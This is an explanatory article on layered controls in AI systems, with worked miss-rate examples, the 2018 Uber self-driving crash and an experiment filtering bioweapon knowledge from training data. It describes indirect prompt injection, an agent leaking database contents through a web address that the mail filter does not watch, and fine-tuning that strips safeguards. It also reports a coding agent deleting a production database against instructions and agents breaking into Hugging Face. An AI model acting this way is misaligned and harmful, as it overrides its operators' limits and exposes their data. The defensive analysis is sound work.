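# Control points in AI systems: data, model, execution and organisation

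## What control points are, and how a gap at one level undoes the others

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. An AI system built on one has many other parts. People choose the texts the model learns from, connect it to documents and tools, write the software that carries out its requests, and decide who may use the result and for what. A control point is a place among these parts where a person or a mechanism can check, change or stop what the system does. Examples include a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, a restriction on who can open a folder, a program that holds back a suspicious email, and a manager who must approve the system's access to the payroll.

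Every control misses something, so developers use several. A second control can catch what the first misses only if both are on the same path to a harm. A path with no controls can account for most of the harm that still occurs.

### The four levels

An office assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents and can send email for them is an example of an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. It has controls at four levels.

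The data level covers what a model learns from and what it reads in use. A developer can leave texts on a dangerous subject out of the training set. A company that only deploys the assistant has more control over what it reads, and can make the document search return only files that the employee asking may open. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar assistant at an insurer. An officer may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472, and the search does not apply that rule unless someone builds it in. The company can also record who added each document and on what authority. This guards against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a document containing instructions for the assistant. Neither the access limits nor the records help when the assistant takes a file that the employee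 may read and sends it to an unauthorised outsider.

Model-level controls are dispositions the model acquires in training, such as refusing harmful requests, keeping to the task, or stopping to ask when unsure. They apply when an employee asks outright for help defrauding a customer, but they are weaker against the planted document. As Darapaneni and colleagues explain, the model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one undifferentiated sequence of text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a rule into the model's instructions and counting it as enforced. Baracaldo's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Further training can make such lapses rarer, but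 Baracaldo still counts even a hardened model as a single layer of protection.

The execution level is the software around the running model. It includes permissions, which fix the tools and files the assistant can use, and gates, which check an action before it happens and allow it, block it or pass it to a person. It also includes sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems, and monitors, which are programs or people that read the model's reasoning, actions or logs and raise an alarm. A gate on outgoing mail can stop the assistant from sending a customer list to a stranger, whether the cause is a planted instruction or a mistake. But the gate can't help if the assistant misreads a contract and an employee acts on its wrong answer, because the assistant has attempted no forbidden action for the gate to block.

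The organisational level consists of the people, rules and decisions that set up the other controls, switch them on, check them and answer for them, including to regulators. Somebody has to be responsible for the assistant's list of permissions and respond when the monitor raises an alarm. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that excessive permissions are usually left over from prototyping, when engineers granted them broadly for convenience. A review before launch catches those permissions, but it can't catch a bad email that arrives once the assistant is in use. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, picture the organisational level as the neck of an hourglass. Laws, ethical principles and outside pressure enter at the top, and they reach the AI system only if the organisation translates them into working practice.

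Other papers divide the control points differently. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates protection into four layers: infrastructure, the inputs that shape behaviour, the behaviour itself, and final high-impact decisions. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) follows the stages of an agent's work from perceiving to acting. Both agree that the layers deal with different failures and cannot replace one another, which matters more than how the layers are divided. For example, according to the survey, guardrails at the moment of action cannot fully neutralise poisoned input.

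### Controls on the same route

A route is the series of steps by which a harm comes about. On one route, somebody plants an instruction in a shared document, the assistant reads it, and an email carries the customer list out of the company. Suppose two controls stand on this route, a filter that screens documents and a gate that screens mail, and each has a miss rate of 10%, meaning that it lets through one harmful case in ten. If they fail independently, so that a miss by the filter makes a miss by the gate no likelier, the gate catches nine-tenths of what the filter missed. The share that passes both is 10% × 10% = 1%. In general, for controls with miss rates m₁, m₂, …, mₖ on one route,

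share that gets through = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ.

Multiplying failure rates can make a set of mediocre controls look very reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm occurs only if all ten fail, the combined failure rate is one in ten billion.

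Engineers call this strategy defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels for nuclear plants. First, sound design and construction should prevent abnormal operation. Second, control and surveillance systems should detect and correct it. Third, safety systems should handle the accidents that the designers planned for. The fourth level is meant to contain severe accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. AI developers have adopted the principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing use of systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters and other monitors, but it also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

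The usual picture comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the barrier's weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the controls fail independently. Otherwise, the joint miss rate is the first control's miss rate times the second's miss rate *among the cases that the first let through*. If the mail gate misses half of what gets past the document filter, the joint rate is 10% × 50% = 5%, five times the 1% expected under independence. If the gate misses exactly the cases that the filter misses, the joint rate is 10% and the gate adds nothing. Dung and Mai likewise note that if the failures of their ten techniques were perfectly correlated, the combined failure rate would go back up to 10%.

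Controls can fail together without sharing any component. Suppose four-fifths of attempts are crude and two controls always catch them, while one-fifth are subtle and each control independently misses half of those. Each control then misses 10% of all attempts, but 5% get past both (20% × 50% × 50%), rather than the 1% you would expect from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

Darapaneni and colleagues list more specific causes of checks failing together. A model that judges the output of another model from the same family tends to fail on the same input. Two filters that cannot parse Telugu written in Latin script will both miss an attack written that way. In the patient-safety glossary of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the entry on the *swiss cheese model* describes a hurried technologist who hangs an X-ray backwards and a hurried surgeon who does not notice. Hurry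 is the common cause, the one fault that weakens several protections at once. The IAEA group worried about fire, flood and earthquake because each could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. In an AI system, the nearest equivalent is probably an organisational decision, such as an administrator's order to relax all checks during a test. Experiments can measure how often the checks on an agent's actions fail together, and product-rule figures deserve suspicion until somebody has measured this.

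### Controls on different routes

A control can also work well and still miss an attack that doesn't pass through it. Darapaneni and colleagues applied the product rule to several kinds of attack on their insurance assistant, using detection rates they chose for illustration. When the user types the attack directly, the model misses 40%, a filter on the user's input 30% and a filter on the output 50%, so 6% of attacks get past all three. When the attack is planted in a document, the model misses 80%. The input filter doesn't check retrieved documents, so it only lowers the figure to 76%, and the output filter lowers it to 42%. When the assistant retrieves a file that the user has no right to see, all three controls miss it every time. Only access control on the documents prevents this, and it lets 2% through.

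These figures are illustrative, but they show why counting controls is uninformative. A control misses 100% of the cases that never reach it, so multiplying by its miss rate leaves the combined miss rate for those cases unchanged.

Now put guarded and unguarded routes together. Suppose 95% of harmful attempts against the office assistant go by email and meet two independent controls that miss 10% each. The other 5% take a route that nobody guards: the assistant can also open web pages, and a web address can carry company data to whoever runs the site. The share of attempts that succeed is

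0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%.

More than five-sixths of the successful attempts came through the route that carried one-twentieth of the traffic. The next table shows what various changes would do.

| Situation | Through the email route | Through the web route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controls on email, none on the web | 0.95% | 5% | 5.95% |
| A third 10% control on email | 0.095% | 5% | 5.095% |
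| Perfect controls on email | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| One 10% control on the web route | 0.95% | 0.5% | 1.45% |
| Web access removed, and those attempts fail | 0.95% | 0% | 0.95% |
| Web access removed, and those attempts move to email | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Even if email security could be made perfect, the share of attempts that get through would fall by less than one percentage point, while a single mediocre check on the open route would cut it by four and a half. If g is the share of attempts that take the open route and M is the joint miss rate on the guarded one, the total share that gets through is (1 − g) × M + g, which can't fall below g however small M becomes.

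The example also treats g as fixed, as though attempts were split between the two routes by chance. That may be a fair approximation for accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how people in health care understand Reason's model, stresses that the model's holes open and close at random and that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. But an attacker who fails on the email route and then looks for another way out will end up on the web route far more often than one time in twenty. If half of all attempts take the web route, the total is 50.5%. As g approaches one, the total approaches 100%, even though both email controls work as well as before. An AI agent trying to complete a task can also look for another route, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

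### Checking every access

People working on computer security faced the problem of the unguarded route half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people who were not all cleared to see everything stored there. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to get round the protections. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof and must always run. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two conditions.

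The report applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware reliably confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not meet the conditions for a checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Penetration teams had already broken in more than once.

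In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the condition that a check must always run the name it still has, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They included start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are most tempted to suspend the checks. They also distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the user's authority may have changed in the meantime. They explained that security is hard to achieve because it is a negative requirement, so showing that a system meets it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

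Complete mediation and defence in depth thus reduce different terms of the sum. Adding layers lowers M, the share that gets through where controls exist. Complete mediation lowers g but does not guarantee the quality of each check. Anderson acknowledged this limit, noting that the reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that physical security and communications are sound.

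### What a system can do and what its rules cover

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) restates the old problem for AI agents. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, draws one boundary around everything a system can do and another around everything its rules and checks cover. Different people usually draw these boundaries at different times, and the two seldom match. Capabilities inside both boundaries are under control. Capabilities that the rules and checks don't cover are risk, and McCann uses the word "theatre" for rules about things the system cannot do.

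McCann's illustration is close to the office assistant. An agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and opens that address with the browsing tool, which the filter does not watch. Meanwhile the same filter scans subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to card data. A compliance officer counting rules would find more rules than the agent needs and still miss the leak. (McCann allows that a rule for a missing capability can have other uses, such as preparing for a planned feature.)

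Engineers can at least list the capabilities of ordinary software at launch, but an agent combines tool calls as it runs, so the number of possible sequences grows with every tool. Two tools allow 16 different sequences of four calls, and three allow 81. McCann also argues that small gaps compound over long tasks. If monitoring covers 99% of the pathways and each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside it, the chance of at least one unmonitored action is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. These figures show how soon a determined agent could come across a gap. They are not accident rates, because an unmonitored action need not be harmful and most of the thousand will be routine.

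McCann relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, to claim that such gaps are unavoidable. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. "Never breaks the company's rules" is such a property, so no tool can examine arbitrary programs in advance and correctly sort the safe from the unsafe. This is true, but it supports the argument less than McCann's presentation suggests, because a mail gate only has to assess one email, not predict everything a program might ever do. McCann grants this, then argues that filters fail because nobody can specify "harmful" or "private" exactly enough for a rule to catch every case. That is a reason to expect filters to miss some cases. No theorem is needed to explain the mismatch between the boundaries, which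 arises when somebody adds a browsing tool and nobody extends the filter to cover it.

McCann proposes making the boundaries coincide by construction. The agent's program can only compute, and its sole output is a structured request for an action. A single checkpoint carries out or refuses every request. Any new tool is therefore controlled from the start, because the agent can use it only through the checkpoint. The design closely resembles Anderson's reference monitor. In the sum, it drives g towards zero and leaves M unchanged. A checkpoint that only checks whether the assistant has permission to send email will let through a permitted email full of trade secrets. McCann acknowledges that such a system faithfully enforces a bad policy, and adds that most existing agent software would need rebuilding to adopt the design.

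A company that discovers an open route can, short of rebuilding, put a control on it or remove the capability that creates it. McCann is sceptical of further layers, arguing that each costs more and catches less. That is true on a route that already has several controls, as with the third email control, but not of the first control on an open route, which cut the total from 5.95% to 1.45%. Adding a control makes sense when the work needs the capability and somebody can say where the check should go. But controls can also block legitimate requests, and in the illustrative model of Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of them.

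Removal suits capabilities that the work does not need. If the office assistant has no reason to browse the web, removing the browser blocks the route in the example and every other sequence of actions that includes a web page, even those nobody has thought of, so there is no miss rate to estimate. Saltzer and Schroeder called this rule least privilege, meaning that each program should run with only the privileges its job requires. They paired it with refusal by default, under which the system permits only what someone has expressly allowed. Mistakes in such a system tend to show up quickly because users complain that something does not work, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

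The assistant needs to send email, since that is half its job, but the company can restrict it to colleagues' addresses. The company can also split a dangerous combination of capabilities between two models. Darapaneni and colleagues describe such a design, by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model reads untrusted documents but has no tools, and another has the tools but sees only a structured summary of the documents. A planted instruction can then mislead only the model that cannot act on it. In their illustrative figures, this lowers the success rate of planted instructions from 42% to 4.2%. The design requires an extra model run and a separate check on the channel between the two models.

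### Why a gap is not always a bypass

A gap is a control that is absent, switched off, misconfigured or not acted on. A bypass is a route to harm with no working control along it. The difference determines how serious a fault is, but people often confuse the two.

Suppose an engineer reindexes the company's documents and the access filter stops working, so the assistant can now retrieve the salary file for anyone. If an outsider has planted an instruction to mail that file to a private address, the mail gate can still block the email. If the filter and the gate each missed 10% of attempts independently, this gap raises the outsider's chance of success from 1% to 10%. But if an employee asks the assistant what a colleague earns, the answer appears on the screen and there is no email for the gate to block. For this harm, the same gap is a bypass. The severity of the broken filter therefore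 depends on which harms it was meant to prevent and which other controls could still prevent each one.

The surviving control also makes the gap harder to notice. As long as the mail gate stops the outsider's attempts, no data leaves the company and nobody looks for a broken filter. The IAEA's advisory group had a rule that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. For the office assistant, that means taking the salary file out of the index until the filter works again, even though the mail gate has stopped every attempt so far. If someone switches the gate off too, perhaps to clear a backlog of wrongly blocked messages, no working control is left on the outsider's route.

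## The 2018 Uber test-car crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Few later AI cases have had such a thorough outside investigation. The investigators had the car's logs and video of the operator, and they also examined how Uber managed safety and what Arizona required of the company.

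### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects on the road with radar, cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and finally predicted where the object would go.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An object in the "other" class had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

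The car's log shows what this meant for Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road from the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
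| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software relabelled the pedestrian, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, the typical goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along the road, while she was crossing it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software first registered an emergency. The car had travelled more than 80 metres in the 4.4 seconds since the software first detected her.

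The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system gave her no sound or light to signal that it had begun. When the second ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits permitted only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

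Even without the delay, Uber's own limits would have kept the car from reaching the maximum braking they permitted before it hit her. At 5 metres per second cubed, a car needs 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. About six seconds before impact, the operator had looked down towards the phone on which she was streaming a television show, and she had looked up again with about one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

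### What failed at each level

The four levels fit this car loosely, because its designers wrote rules for much of what a language model would learn in training. The discarded history of Herzberg's positions is closest to a data-level failure. The sensors had recorded these positions, but the part of the software that predicted her path did not receive them. The NTSB report does not cover the data Uber used to train the software.

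At the model level, the software was designed on the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. It did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians elsewhere, and could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people also crossed away from crosswalks and prepared its test operators for this, with training that included motorised dummies standing in for jaywalkers. The operators met jaywalkers routinely, and by the time of the crash Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

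Three execution-level controls could still have acted. The first was Uber's emergency braking, with the limits described above. The second was the Volvo's factory-fitted system, which warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. Uber switched this system off whenever the automated driving was on.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have given a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated limit for pedestrians was also 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation,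 had similar results. In that test, the same car model, travelling at the same speed, either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

The third control was the operator, who acted as both monitor and gate. On a later night, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg, dressed in similar clothes, from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react in time. During the trip, the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap.

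At the organisational level, Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The company banned operators from using phones at the wheel, and a camera in each car filmed them, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber should have realised from this that the problem went beyond one person. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator involved in the Tempe crash.

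Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, had the driver record the mistakes as well, and used the freed staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

Arizona added almost no safeguards of its own and, in effect, also relied on the operator. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor signed an executive order that required companies to file a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Companies that kept an operator in the car only had to obey the ordinary traffic laws and regulations, so Uber filed nothing.

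The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

### How the controls weakened one another

Uber switched off the Volvo system for technical reasons. The two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands. Two controls that each work alone can interfere with each other in the same machine, and the quickest remedy is to turn one off.

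That remedy is reasonable only if the remaining control does the other's job, and here it did not. The car could brake at about 0.9 g on that road, but Uber's software limited braking to 0.7 g and would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

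The second mechanism is automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. The research indicates that people are worse at detecting rare failures. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

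This breaks the independence that multiplying miss rates requires. Suppose that the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and that an alert operator misses one in ten of those, so that one hazard in 10,000 leads to a crash. Engineers then make the software ten times better. After months of uneventful driving, however, the operator misses nine in ten of the hazards that remain. The new crash rate is

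1/10,000 × 9/10 = 9 in 100,000.

With these invented numbers, a tenfold improvement in the software cuts crashes by only a tenth. The example shows how one control can lower the value of another without any technical connection between them. This can happen even when the cases that are difficult for one control are easy for the other. The software failed to identify Herzberg correctly, but anyone watching the road would have seen her clearly.

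Complacency may not fully explain the operator's behaviour. She put her phone in place before the journey began, and streaming a show throughout the drive was a deliberate breach of the rules as well as a lapse of attention. But the automation made the breach possible, since a driver in an ordinary car could hardly have looked away for 26.5 seconds and stayed on the road. Nothing bad had happened on any earlier trip, either.

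By March 2018, Uber had turned off the factory braking, restricted its own braking and removed the second employee. Uber had a reason for each decision, but together they meant that it relied on one person, whom nobody was checking, to prevent a crash.

### The objection to adding safeguards

In *Normal Accidents*, written before the Tempe crash, the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave reasons to doubt that adding more layers of safeguards is a good response to such accidents. He argued that small failures in a complex system can interact in ways nobody anticipated and so defeat the safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, operators have no time to work out what is happening. Adding safeguards makes the system more complex and so can create new kinds of accident. The publisher's summary of the book notes that tests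 of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl. Perrow concluded that some systems are too dangerous to build at all.

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this kind of scepticism to the extra guards that many experts wanted at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might bring less security, and the design researcher Donald Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates each of them:

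- A single fault can disable every layer. A DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines in case one broke, but they all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.
- People shirk when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because of switches installed upside down.
- People who feel better protected take more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

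Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

The security analyst Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these are reasons to think carefully about extra guards, and that they do not show that extra guards fail to help. Much depends on how strongly each guard weakens the others. By the product rule for miss rates, n independent guards who each stop an attack with probability e together stop it with probability

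1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84% effective, three are 83% effective, and six have no effect. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100%.

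Nobody had data to choose between these curves. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with growing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but not for risk-taking. But a simulation's results depend on its author's assumptions about how people behave. Bunn recommended measuring performance instead. American nuclear sites already staged mock attacks with laser weapons, which could show how well guard forces of different sizes performed.

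Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply to Perrow in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They agree that duplicate safeguards add complexity and encourage risk-taking, but think he was wrong to treat duplication as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control, for instance, keeps aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

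The Tempe crash gives Perrow and Sagan some support. The radar conflict arose because Uber added one complex system to another. Responsibility also shifted, since the software's designers counted on the operator to handle emergencies while she behaved as though the software would. Uber's fear of false alarms resembles Norman's fourth point. Emergency braking was a nuisance when it interrupted testing, so the engineers restrained it.

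The objection is weak as an account of the whole crash, though. Perrow's accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw, whereas Uber and Volvo knew about the radar conflict, and Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. Uber also increased the danger by removing safeguards. The factory braking is the clearest example, because it had its own way of recognising pedestrians and did not depend on the operator's attention. The tests suggest that it would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

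The case for the second employee is less certain. The NTSB thought that person could help watch the road and remind the driver of her duties, and the driver would have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague. But the colleague's main task was taking notes, and Sagan's argument about shirking applies to two people in a car as much as to guards at a gate. Uber could have checked whether a second person helped by reviewing the video from its in-car cameras, which were already recording how often operators looked away, both alone and with a colleague.

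### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph stops in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. Dulac and colleagues favour this kind of change, since it makes the task of every other control easier and adds nothing that can interfere with those controls.

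The company also changed the controls. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber abolished the one-second delay, allowed braking to build four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. The Volvo system now stayed on. Two people rode in each car again, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

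In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. That is encouraging, but engineers can be expected to fix a specific failure they have studied for months. The restored braking and the second employee matter more for the next failure, which may be quite different.

The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Nobody at Uber was convicted for the decisions that had left her as the only remaining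 control.

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. As amended in June 2025, the order gives them five days to report a serious crash if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Serious crashes include those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, or in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report lesser crashes monthly. The order gives the regulator information only after a crash. To catch problems earlier, the NTSB had asked for every company testing on public roads to be required to submit a safety report, and for the regulator to judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including how it kept its operators attentive.

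## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A control on training data acts before the model exists, whereas Uber's safeguards all acted on a car that was already on the road. If a developer leaves out texts that explain how to do something dangerous, the model may never learn it, which would leave less for later controls to block.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing knowledge related to biological weapons from training data. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. They trained some language models on ordinary text and others on text with that subject removed, then attacked the models to see whether the knowledge came back. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other public filtering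 experiments at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion.

### How the filter works

A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely at a reasonable cost. The team therefore put a cheap check in front of a careful one. They started from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Besides test questions, it includes 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. A large language model read these documents and drew up a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen". The full filter then has two stages:

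1. A program looks for the terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training set, which settles the matter for about 91% of documents.
2. A classifier, which is a small language model that sorts texts, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. The filter drops documents above a set threshold and keeps the others.

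The word search alone might remove harmless texts, such as a leaflet on kitchen hygiene. The classifier is meant to keep such texts in the training data. The team trained it on 198,184 examples of dual-use biology, general biology and other writing. Running it took 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. The team's strong filter dropped everything the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A weaker filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed only 4.96%. The team preferred removing too much to removing too little. To keep the comparison fair, they repeated a little of the remaining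 text so that the filtered models trained on as much text as the others.

The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one, and with versions made safe only after their initial training by a method called circuit breaking. This method uses further training to change the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading. It aims to keep the activity the same on harmless text but make it unrelated to what it was before on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer use what it knows. In some versions, the researchers also disturbed the internal activity during this training to provoke unwanted answers, and trained the model to resist.

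### What the filtered models knew

The team measured knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, which cover facts close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Guessing among the four possible answers scores 25%, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter tests. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other used 1,076 questions, hid the options from the model, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

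The filtered models did no better than chance on the test with hidden options. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above the models with circuit breaking. The team found no loss of ability outside biology when it tested the models on general knowledge in 53 subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

These were weak models, though. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP questions, not far above the score from picking the longest answer. So the experiment shows only that filtering can keep a model from acquiring a modest amount of knowledge. It could not test whether a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.

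### Putting the knowledge back

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Companies use it to adapt models to their work, but attackers can also use it to undo safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's own biology documents for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters), using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still scored low at the end. The team reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with circuit breaking.

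Safety training applied after a model has learned dangerous knowledge probably hides that knowledge without deleting it, so a little fine-tuning uncovers it again. If the knowledge was filtered out of the training data, the model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

The contrast was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject didn't change. A company could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident while fine-tuning a model on its own documents.

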